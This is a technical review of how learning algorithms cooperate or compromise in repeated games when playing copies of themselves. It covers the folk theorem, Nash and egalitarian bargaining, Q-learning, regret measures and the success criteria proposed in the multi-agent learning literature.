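# Cooperation and compromise in self-play: what a learning agent needs to reach mutually beneficial outcomes

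## What can players of a repeated game gain by compromising?

Self-play is play among copies of the same learning algorithm. Researchers in multi-agent learning use it to test how well an algorithm performs when paired with a copy of itself. Two copies play a simple game many times, each adjusting its behaviour to the payoffs it receives, and the researchers compare what the copies end up earning with what they could have earned. The copies often earn less than they could have. In many games, each learns the move that pays best against the other's current behaviour, and the pair settles on an outcome that is worse for both than another arrangement they could have reached. An algorithm that cooperates or compromises finds such better arrangements where they exist and keeps to them.

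Cooperation in self-play matters in practice because, as DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) note in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, if several users adopt the same algorithm, its copies will meet, and each user will want the highest reward that cooperation allows. Cooperation that benefits the players may harm outsiders. For example, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high are cooperating at the customers' expense. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) observe in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that economists consider harmful the same behaviour that reinforcement-learning researchers usually want.

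### One round and many rounds

A stage game is a single round in which all players simultaneously choose from a fixed set of actions, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. In a repeated game, the same players repeat that round indefinitely. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

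| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the better move in a single round whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only one-shot equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies for a single round from which no player gains by deviating alone. Each player earns 1 in this equilibrium, but would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

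A payoff of 1 is also what each player can secure with no help from the other. The general name for this quantity is the maximin value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

$$v_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{a_{-i}} r_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, which may be random, $a_{-i}$ is the action of everyone else, and $r_i$ is the resulting expected payoff. Allowing random strategies raises the maximin value of matching pennies from −1 to 0. In this game, one player wins 1 from the other if their two coins show the same side, and loses 1 if they differ. A player who always shows heads can lose every round, while a player who tosses the coin averages 0 against any opponent. The maximin value is sometimes also called the minimax or security value.

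In the repeated game, a player cares about its average payoff per round over the long run, or about a discounted sum in which each round counts slightly less than the one before. Strategies can now depend on earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. Constant cooperation earns 3 per round, and no strategy averages more. Two tit-for-tat players therefore earn 3 each per round, and their strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game, because neither player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy.

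### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is one point in a large region of payoffs that repeated-game equilibria can support. The folk theorem describes this region for two players who care enough about the future. Any pair of average payoffs that they could produce, including by mixing the stage game's outcomes, is the average payoff of some repeated-game equilibrium if it gives each player more than its maximin value.

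For the prisoner's dilemma above, the achievable payoff pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Removing the pairs that give either player less than 1 leaves a smaller figure with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). Players reach the points between the stage game's outcomes by alternating between those outcomes. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, cites results showing that patient players can do this without a shared random signal, because a suitable schedule of actions over time has the same effect.

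*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the short classical proof. The players agree on a pattern of play that yields the desired payoffs. If one player deviates, the other switches permanently to a strategy that holds the deviator to its maximin value. In the prisoner's dilemma, that punishment is defection. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the weight of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3 per round. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of $5(1-\delta) + \delta = 5 - 4\delta$ per round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when $\delta$ is ½ or more.

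Punishing forever may also hurt the punisher, which makes the threat hard to believe. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for two players deals with this by making the punishment temporary. After a deviation, each player plays to minimize the most the other can earn for a set number of rounds. They then return to the agreed pattern, and any further deviation restarts the count. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that enduring it and then returning to cooperation is better than getting only the maximin value forever.

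All of this requires that no round is known to be the last. In a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, players have no reason to cooperate in the final round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The only equilibrium is therefore to defect in every round.

Crandall and Goodrich concluded that learning algorithms should aim for something better than a one-shot equilibrium. Many earlier algorithms aimed for one, although in games like this it is about the worst outcome that self-interested players would accept. The folk theorem doesn't help in choosing a better target, because it also allows very unequal equilibria. For example, if one player cooperates in every round while its partner defects in two rounds out of three, their payoffs are (1, 4⅓). This point lies on the edge of the region, and equilibria exist arbitrarily close to it.

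### Where there is something to gain

How much players can gain by compromising depends on the game. Crandall and Goodrich sort games into three classes, which later papers have largely kept. In competitive games, the players cannot all exceed their maximin values. In common-interest games, they want the same outcome. In conflicting-interest games, they want different outcomes but can all gain by compromising. The table gives payoffs for five of Crandall and Goodrich's examples. Where an equilibrium involves random play, the entry is an expected payoff.

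| Game | Class | Maximin value | One-shot equilibrium payoffs | Highest equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Competitive | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Stag hunt | Common-interest | 2 | (2, 2), (2.88, 2.88), (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Conflicting-interest | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Chicken | Conflicting-interest | 2 | (2, 3.5), (3.5, 2), (2.67, 2.67) | (3, 3) |
| Shapley's game | Conflicting-interest | ⅓ | (⅓, ⅓) | (½, ½) |

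Matching pennies leaves nothing to negotiate, since whatever one player wins the other loses. A learner does well there by being unpredictable.

In the stag hunt, each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action gives each player 4 if both take it, but gives −5 to a player who takes it alone. The safe action gives 3 if the partner takes the risk and 2 otherwise. Both players prefer the outcome in which both take the risk, and that outcome is an equilibrium even if the game is played only once. But the risky action is worth taking only if the partner will take it with a probability above ⅞, so a cautious learner keeps choosing the safe action and getting 2.

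The difficulty is different in Chicken, where each player can yield or hold firm. If both yield, they get 3 each. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 3.5. If both hold firm, they get 1 each. Against a partner who always holds firm, a player does best to yield and take 2. Two copies of a stubborn algorithm can end up with 1 each, while a copy that yields too easily ends up with its maximin value of 2. Even taking turns at holding firm earns each player only 2.75 on average, less than the 3 from both yielding.

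Shapley's game clearly shows the benefit of taking turns. Each player has three actions. Of the nine combinations, three give a payoff of 1 to the first player and 0 to the second, three do the reverse, and three give both players 0. At the one-shot equilibrium, both players choose at random, so neither scores in a third of the rounds on average, and each earns ⅓ per round. If they instead alternate who wins, one of them scores in every round and each averages ½. The compromise is visible only over several rounds, since one player gets the whole payoff in each.

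A learner that sees only its own payoffs may not know which kind of game it is in. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) shows this with an example. The row player's first action earns 0.3 or 1.0, depending on the partner's move, and its second earns 0.0 or 0.7. The first action is better in a single round whatever the partner does. Depending on the partner's payoffs, the game could be a competitive game, a common-interest game in which both players can get 1.0, or a prisoner's dilemma in which the sensible deal gives the row player 0.7 and its partner 0.6. The row player needs its second action for a good outcome only in the prisoner's dilemma, and it cannot tell from its own payoffs whether it is in one.

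### Which deal?

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient and mutual defection is not, but the outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other 0 is also efficient. Because efficiency doesn't determine how the players divide the gains, researchers who want a single target usually take one from bargaining theory.

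The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible payoff pair that maximises the product of the players' gains over their maximin values, $(u_1 - v_1)(u_2 - v_2)$. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) derives a solution in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Learning algorithms seldom meet those assumptions, especially full knowledge of the other side's preferences, so the solution is more useful as a benchmark for their results than as a prediction of them.

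The egalitarian bargaining solution is the feasible pair of payoffs that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains. If several pairs tie, the solution is the one with the highest larger gain. The two solutions are the same point in symmetric games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, but they differ when the players have unequal opportunities.

DiGiovanni and Zell describe two friends who can reach any mixture of the outcomes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 5), and who get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The efficient pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 5), where $u_2 = 5 - 5u_1$. The Nash solution maximises $u_1(5 - 5u_1)$. The derivative, $5 - 10u_1$, is zero at $u_1 = ½$, which gives (½, 5/2). The egalitarian solution sets the two gains equal, so $u_1 = 5 - 5u_1$ and each friend gets 5/6. The Nash solution therefore gives each friend their preferred outcome half the time. The egalitarian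 solution gives the first friend theirs five times out of six, because it is worth only 1 to them, while the second friend's is worth 5.

Which of these is fairer depends partly on whether the two payoffs are in comparable units. If the second friend's payoffs are divided by 5, as if converted to another currency, the Nash solution keeps the same schedule of turns, while the egalitarian one moves from five turns in six to an even split. This favours the Nash solution for algorithms that serve users with different measures of success. The advantage of the egalitarian solution is that new opportunities never leave a player worse off. Under the Nash solution, they can. For example, two players with a fallback of (0, 0) who can reach mixtures of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (¾, ¾) get ¾ each under the Nash solution. If (1, 0.7) also becomes available, the Nash solution moves there, and the second player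 loses 0.05 even though every earlier option is still open.

### Learners and their copies

Many of the algorithms in this field build on Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards. The learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The number is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action there. In a repeated game the state is usually the pair of moves in the previous round, or there is no state at all. After taking action $a$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the learner moves its estimate a little way towards what it has just experienced:

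$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. The estimates converge to the true values if the rules of the environment do not change, the learner explores enough, and the learning rate falls suitably. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes the simplest way to apply the method to games, in which each learner ignores the others and treats them as part of the environment. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, because the environment contains another learner and keeps changing.

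*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search methods, found that authors use the term "self-play" in different senses and suggested that the lack of a standard definition may be why. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes play against past versions of an agent as well as against present copies. For questions about cooperation, the important difference is what the copies share.

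Shoham and colleagues use the term self-play when all agents adopt the same learning procedure. Each copy has its own table and learns from its own payoffs, so chance can lead the copies to different behaviour. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study two such learners in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Bertrand and colleagues instead let one shared table choose both players' moves, so every update changes both players at once. This makes cooperation much easier to reach. A Q-learner that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma has 16 possible strategies, so two separate learners can be in any of 256 combinations, most of them mismatched. With a shared table, only the 16 matched combinations exist, and neither player can be left cooperating alone because its partner has learnt a different strategy. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared-table assumption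 the major limitation of their analysis.

Self-play with language models often involves no updates to the model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran separate instances of one model for a single round, with no communication or shared memory, and told each instance only that its counterpart was the same model. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds. Any cooperation in such tests comes from the model's earlier training and from what it can work out during the game.

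### The cost of taking the partner as given

Suppose a learner in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its partner cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the learner does. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average, and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. Defecting earns $1 + p$ more for every $p$, so evidence about how often the partner cooperates will never change the learner's choice. If the partner is a copy with the same belief, both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. The arithmetic is right, but the learner is wrong to believe that its behaviour doesn't affect its partner's. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, copies the learner's previous move, so its rate of cooperation is the learner's own rate one round earlier.

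The same mistake can lower a player's payoff even when only one side has a tempting move. Shoham and colleagues give a game in which the row player earns 1 more from Down than from Up, whatever the column player does. If the row player plays Down, the column player's best reply gives them 2 and 1, respectively. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player learns a different reply, and they earn 3 and 2. The row player gives up 1 in each round by playing Up, but the column player's new reply is worth 2 more to it, so it gains 1 overall. A learner that takes its partner's behaviour as given will never discover this gain.

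Q-learners behave less uniformly than the argument suggests, even without memory. Bertrand and colleagues summarise earlier theory showing that, in the memoryless case, there is always a defecting equilibrium and never a fully cooperative one, though some payoffs and exploration rates add a resting point with partial cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) gives an example from simulations. When the gains from cooperating were large, pairs of memoryless learners cooperated for a while, switched to defecting when their estimate of the value of cooperating fell too low, and returned to cooperating once their estimate for defecting had also collapsed. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this cooperation, because the learners could not remember a betrayal.

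Remembering a single round has a larger effect, because it makes three symmetric equilibria possible: constant defection; grim trigger, which cooperates only as long as both players have done so; and win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. They do not all exist for every set of payoffs. Bertrand and colleagues' condition for Pavlov is that the discount factor must exceed the extra gain from a betrayal divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. For the 2005 payoffs, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1. If the reward for betrayal is 4 instead of 5, as in DiGiovanni and Zell's version of the game, the threshold is ½. Meylahn and Schäfer found that where cooperative equilibria exist, two separate learners that never stop exploring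 can spend most of their time in cooperative strategies. They also spend time in constant defection, and the proportions depend on the payoffs, the discount factor and the rate of exploration.

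## Which properties define a learner that cooperates or compromises?

Q-learning comes from problems with a single learner, where success means earning as much reward as the environment allows. In a repeated game, the most a learner can earn depends on its partner's behaviour, which in turn depends on the learner's. Researchers therefore had to define what counts as success. Their first requirements specified how a learner should respond to its partner, and they rule out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later requirements set minimum payoffs, which were low at first and which researchers raised over time.

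### Best replies and convergence

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two requirements for a learner, rationality and convergence, in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*. Both refer to stationary strategies, which choose each action with the same probability in every round. A learner is rational if, whenever the other players settle on stationary strategies, it settles on a best response to them. It is convergent if it always settles on a stationary strategy itself. As Powers and Shoham point out in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, no rational learner can be guaranteed to converge against every opponent. Bowling and Veloso therefore concentrated on convergence in self-play.

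In self-play, the two requirements largely determine the outcome. If all copies settle on stationary strategies, and each strategy is a best response to the others, the copies are by definition in a one-shot equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, so copies that meet both requirements must defect and earn 1 each. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each, even though tit-for-tat violates both requirements. It is not stationary, because its moves depend on the previous round, and against a partner who always cooperates it earns 3 when defecting would earn 5.

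The first algorithm to meet both requirements in all repeated games was AWESOME, which Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) describe in *AWESOME*. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". Earlier proofs covered only games with two players and two actions each, or assumed that players could see each other's probabilities. AWESOME handles any finite number of players and actions, and needs to see only the actions. It does assume that the players know the game, and that all copies compute the same one-shot equilibrium at the start. It then works as follows:

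1. The algorithm plays its part of the equilibrium for a block of rounds, called an epoch. Its hypothesis is that everyone else is doing the same.
2. After the epoch, it compares how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If all the differences are small, it keeps the hypothesis and continues.
3. If a difference is too large, it rejects the hypothesis, picks one action at random and plays only that. Its hypothesis is now that everyone is stationary. After each epoch, it switches to another action if that action would have done significantly better against the behaviour it has just seen.
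4. If a player's frequencies change too much between epochs, the algorithm rejects this hypothesis as well. It then discards everything it has learnt and restarts from step 1.

AWESOME makes its tests stricter and its epochs longer over time. With fixed epochs and tolerances, a player choosing at random would eventually produce an unusual epoch by chance, so AWESOME would keep restarting. If the epochs lengthen fast enough, each restart has a positive probability of being the last. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that the probability that AWESOME stops restarting without converging is zero. With probability 1, it therefore reaches a best response to stationary opponents and a one-shot equilibrium in self-play. Each copy in self-play tests its own actions along with everyone else's, so a run of chance moves that makes one copy restart makes them all restart, which keeps them synchronised.

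In an experiment with Shapley's game, AWESOME met its requirements in full, but two copies playing each other still missed an available compromise. Over 2,500 rounds, they never rejected the equilibrium hypothesis and kept choosing at random. That earns each copy an expected ⅓ per round, while taking turns would have earned each ½.

Conitzer and Sandholm call the two requirements minimal and defend the focus on one-shot equilibria. The equilibria of a repeated game depend on how much the players value the future, and if they hardly value it, only one-shot equilibria remain. Players also sometimes repeat a game only for practice, as when a designer trains an agent to play soccer, so future retaliation has little meaning. These are good reasons to want a learner that can reach a one-shot equilibrium, but weaker reasons to require it to do so in every game, including those in which players care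 about their long-run averages.

### Regret

A second tradition, which began in game theory, compares what a learner earned with what it could have earned. Suppose the learner played actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ while its partner played $b_1, \dots, b_T$. The learner's external regret is the amount by which the best single action would have beaten its actual choices against those same moves:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[r(a, b_t) - r(a_t, b_t)\right]$$

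A learner has no regret, or is universally consistent, if $R_T/T$ tends to zero or below against every partner. This implies the security property, that the learner's long-run average payoff never falls below its maximin value, because for any mixture of moves the partner has made, some fixed action earns at least the maximin value against it. A no-regret learner does at least as well as that action in the long run.

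In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a learner can keep its average regret near zero only by defecting in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so every cooperative move adds at least 1 to the regret of not having always defected. Against tit-for-tat, the learner then earns about 1 per round instead of the 3 it could earn by cooperating, as Powers and Shoham objected. The regret calculation takes the partner's behaviour as given, which is the mistake described in the previous section.

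*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated policy regret as an alternative to external regret. This measure compares the learner's payoff with what another strategy would have earned if the partner had reacted to that strategy. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players without external regret end up at mutual defection and earn 0.2 each. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each and have no lasting repeated policy regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

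Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can keep repeated policy regret low without restrictions on how much players' behaviour depends on the distant past and how much the comparison strategy varies over time. Low repeated policy regret also permits cooperation without requiring it. Against a partner who always defects, no strategy earns more than defecting, so two unconditional defectors also have no repeated policy regret.

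An older measure, policy regret, also takes the partner's reactions into account, but in games it compares the learner only with repeating a single action. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018) showed in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that it can conflict with external regret, because in some settings any sequence of play that does well by one measure does badly by the other. This conflict disappears when the opponent uses the same kind of algorithm. Every sequence of play with no external regret then also has no policy regret, so having no policy regret still allows mutual defection.

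### Learning and teaching

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) argue in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* that learning cannot be separated from teaching. Their example is the previous section's game of Up and Down, which they call the Stackelberg game. By continuing to play Up, the row player can teach its partner the reply that earns the row player 3 instead of 2.

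The earlier criteria penalise this kind of teaching. Each round of Up adds 1 to the row player's external regret, so a no-regret learner has to stop playing it. Two rational, convergent learners must end at the one-shot equilibrium, where the row player gets 2. But a criterion that only rewarded teaching would also fail, because teaching works only on a partner that responds to it. Two copies of the same learner can remain stuck if each waits for the other to give way, as in Chicken.

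### Guarantees about payoffs

Powers and Shoham argued that earlier criteria restricted how a learner plays, when its user cares about what it earns. They proposed three guarantees about the learner's average payoff:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a chosen class, the learner earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to that opponent.
- **Compatibility.** In self-play, the learner earns within $\varepsilon$ of a benchmark based on one-shot equilibria. To find the benchmark, discard every equilibrium that another one Pareto dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good for both players and better for one. The benchmark is the lowest payoff the learner gets in any that remain.
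- **Safety.** Against any opponent at all, the learner earns within $\varepsilon$ of its maximin value.

For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, the guarantees must also hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes in the game and the largest difference between payoffs. Rationality and convergence have no such time limit, so a learner could satisfy both while performing badly for an arbitrarily long finite period.

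Whether targeted optimality requires cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the chosen class of opponents. The best response is the one with the highest average payoff over the whole repeated game, so if the class includes tit-for-tat, the learner must cooperate with it. If the class contains only stationary opponents, as it did for Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, the guarantee never requires cooperation.

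Compatibility is the guarantee meant for copies, but it requires little. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only one-shot equilibrium gives each player 1, so two copies that always defect satisfy it. DiGiovanni and Zell also make this objection. In Chicken, none of the three one-shot equilibria dominates another, and the lowest payoff among them is 2. In Shapley's game, the only equilibrium gives ⅓. These three payoffs equal the players' maximin values, so compatibility adds nothing to safety in these conflicting-interest games. It does in the stag hunt, where the copies must reach the equilibrium that gives each player 4 because it dominates the other two.

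In 2007, Powers and colleagues replaced compatibility with a stronger condition, auto-compatibility, which requires the copies' average payoffs in self-play to be Pareto efficient among all the game's outcomes, not just its one-shot equilibria. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma now fail because mutual cooperation is better for both. Unequal deals still pass, including the previous section's split of 1 and 4⅓, which is efficient and leaves neither copy below its maximin value.

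The 2007 version also allows for mistakes that a learner cannot undo. Suppose that a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against one of two possible opponents. One cooperates until the learner first defects, the other cooperates until the learner first cooperates, and each then defects forever. Either first move makes one of these opponents defect forever, so no learner can guarantee the best payoff against both. Powers and colleagues therefore compare the learner only with the best response still possible after an initial period of exploration.

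### Influence and compromise

In 2005, Crandall and Goodrich set out requirements for a learner that can make and accept deals. The first is the security property, which a learner can satisfy by playing its maximin strategy in every round. A learner that did only this would often earn far less than it could by cooperating, so they added the compromise/cooperate property, which has two parts, influence and compromise.

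The definition of influence uses three sets. The first contains the learner's profitable strategies, which earn more than the learner's maximin value against the partner's current strategy. The second contains the receptive partner strategies, against which the learner has at least one profitable strategy. The third contains the successful openings. An opening is a sequence of actions up to some time $T$, and it succeeds if the partner's strategy stays receptive from then on as long as the learner plays profitable strategies. Influence requires the learner to play a successful opening if one exists, and to use profitable strategies afterwards.

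A partner in the prisoner's dilemma might always defect at first, but switch to tit-for-tat after the learner has cooperated five times in a row. While the partner always defects, no strategy earns the learner more than 1 per round, so the partner's strategy is not receptive. Once the partner plays tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3 per round. Five cooperative moves are therefore a successful opening. The learner loses 5 points by making them, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in each of those rounds, but its long-run average is unaffected. A learner that always plays the best reply to what it has seen so far will never try this opening.

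Compromise, the reverse ability, requires that a partner can influence the learner in any game that isn't competitive. In self-play, the learner's partner is a copy of itself, so an algorithm that tries to lead but never follows fails. The security property limits how much a learner can lose by being open to influence.

By these definitions, none of the eight typical learning algorithms that Crandall and Goodrich classified had both properties. Q-learning and the version of Bowling and Veloso's method in their table had neither. GIGA-WoLF, a later method that has no regret and provably converges in self-play in two-player, two-action games, was secure but did not cooperate. A learner that repeated any action with a satisfactory payoff cooperated with copies of itself in most non-competitive games but was not secure.

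One weakness of the influence requirement is that the learner may not know which openings would succeed. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that a learner might need to be omniscient to meet the requirement in full. They asked instead that it meet the requirement with a large class of learning partners in a large class of games, but they did not specify these classes.

The other weakness is that a profitable strategy only has to earn more than the maximin value, which can be much less than cooperation offers. In Crandall and Goodrich's coordination game, both players earn 2 if both choose the first action, 4 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. A player can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by choosing the first action two-thirds of the time. Two copies that always choose the first action earn 2 each, which is more than the maximin value but half of what they could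 earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies that cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the rest average 1.2 each, which also exceeds the maximin value. Crandall and Goodrich clearly intended a stronger property, since they took it to imply that successful learners should find the best outcome in games like the stag hunt, but their formal definition doesn't guarantee this.

### A higher threshold and a named class of partners

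In 2011, Crandall and Goodrich replaced the two properties with three, all based on the level of compromise, a score that equals 1 when a player's average payoff matches the Nash bargaining solution. Security still requires a long-run average payoff of at least the maximin value in every game and against every partner. Coordination requires a score of at least $1-\varepsilon$, for small $\varepsilon$, in common-interest games, and cooperation requires the same in conflicting-interest games. Both must hold for a class of partners, $\Omega$, which anyone claiming either property must specify.

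The new threshold excludes the weak outcomes that influence allowed. A cooperating learner must now average about 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, ½ in Shapley's game and 4 in the coordination game. The three properties now depend on the payoff, however the learner obtains it, and no longer refer to openings or to who leads whom.

A learner may also earn more than the Nash bargaining solution gives it, for example by holding firm against a partner that yields. Crandall and Goodrich allowed this deliberately, because a self-interested player can sometimes get a better deal than that solution. In self-play, however, one copy can exceed its share only if the other falls short, because the Nash bargaining solution is Pareto efficient. If $\Omega$ includes the learner's own copies, both must reach the threshold, which they can do only close to the Nash bargaining solution.

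There is a good reason to name the partners. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner. Their proof does not rely on partners who hold grudges. It uses partners with whom early mistakes have no lasting cost: if the learner commits to any one action, its long-run average approaches a value that doesn't depend on what happened before. The players earn 1 when they choose the same one of $N$ actions and 0 otherwise, with $N$ at least 3. For every learning algorithm there is a partner of this kind against whom the algorithm's average falls short of its best fixed action by at least

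$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ can be any sufficiently small positive number. For three actions, this bound is close to 1/18 per round, and as the number of actions grows it approaches ½.

The partner does this by continually increasing how long the learner must stay with one action before the partner's behaviour settles, so the learner never finds out what any action would earn in the long run. Ordinary learning rules can cause a milder form of the same problem. One such rule is fictitious play, in which a player gives the best reply to the frequencies of its partner's past actions. Loftin and Oliehoek describe a game in which a fictitious player that has seen one action $n$ times will not change its reply until it has seen the other action $n+1$ times. The time needed to test a better action therefore grows with the time the players have already spent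 on a worse one.

Naming the class of partners makes a claim about a learner testable, but a narrow class can make the claim easy to satisfy. Crandall and Goodrich describe how an algorithm could pass in self-play even when players cannot see each other's payoffs. Each copy could use its first rounds to encode its payoffs in its actions, and both could then compute the Nash bargaining solution and play it. With partners that did not know the code, the algorithm would probably behave like a secure version of fictitious play and miss important compromises. A good score with copies alone may therefore reflect a shared protocol instead of a general ability to compromise.

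### Would a user switch to another algorithm?

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) treats each designer's choice of algorithm as a move in a game, since different designers have no particular reason to choose the same one. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither designer could raise their long-run average payoff by switching to another algorithm while the other designer kept theirs. This must hold for every possible table of payoffs, because the algorithms do not know at the start which game they are playing.

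An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. After a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of actions, each player must earn within $\varepsilon$ of its payoff in some one-shot equilibrium. After a similar number of rounds, a player must be unable to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, except with probability $\delta$.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such equilibria always exist if both players can see each other's actions and payoffs. They adapt the folk theorem by having the algorithms explore the game together, settle on an equilibrium and punish any player that departs from the plan.

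Without access to the other player's payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. The proof uses two games in which the row player has identical payoffs. In the first, the only one-shot equilibrium gives the row player 1 and the column player 500. In the second, the only one-shot equilibrium gives the players 6 and 9, but the equilibrium actions of the first game would give them 1 and 10. The row player cannot tell the games apart, so the column player can always act as if they were playing the first. In the second game, this earns the column player 10 instead of 9 and leaves the row player with 1 instead of 6. Crandall and Goodrich assume that players see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, so their learners cannot count on an efficient learning equilibrium in every game.

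Common-interest games are an exception, even if each player sees only its own actions and payoffs. Both players can choose at random until they have almost certainly tried every combination, and then each can repeat the action it was using when it first received its highest payoff. Since they always receive the same payoffs, they return to the same best outcome, and neither can gain by switching.

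Stability against switching does not require cooperation. The efficient version uses a one-shot equilibrium as its benchmark, so two algorithms that learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma can satisfy it. Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a Pareto version, which requires the players' total payoff to be close to the highest possible. This excludes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6. In other games the highest total may leave one player below its maximin value, so the definition allows side payments between players, though many repeated games offer no way to make them.

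### The criteria compared

The table gives the main requirements and the weakest outcomes that still satisfy them. Payoffs are for the versions of the games in the previous section.

| Criterion | What it demands | Of which partners | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality and convergence | Settling on a stationary best response | Partners that become stationary, and copies | Mutual defection, and ⅓ each in Shapley's game |
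| No external regret | An average as high as the best fixed action would have earned against the partner's actual moves | All partners | Mutual defection, and constant defection against tit-for-tat |
| Liu and colleagues' repeated policy regret | An average close to that of the best comparison strategy, allowing for the partner's reactions | Partners whose dependence on the past is limited | Mutual defection between unconditional defectors |
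| Powers and Shoham's three guarantees | A best response to target opponents, an undominated one-shot equilibrium payoff with copies, and the maximin value otherwise, all within polynomial time | A named class, copies and everyone else, respectively | Mutual defection between copies |
| Powers and colleagues' revision | The same, but with Pareto-efficient payoffs for copies | The same | Very unequal deals between copies, such as 1 and 4⅓ |
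| Security and compromise/cooperate (2005) | At least the maximin value always, and more where the learner can influence its partner | All partners for security, and a large unspecified class for the rest | Small gains, such as 1.2 each in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Security, coordination and cooperation (2011) | At least the maximin value always, and close to the Nash bargaining solution or better in non-competitive games | All partners for security, and a named class for the rest | Success that depends on a code shared by copies, if the class contains only copies |
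| Brafman and Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium | No gain from switching algorithm, and at least a one-shot equilibrium payoff, within polynomial time | The other algorithm in the pair, against any replacement for one's own | Stable mutual defection |

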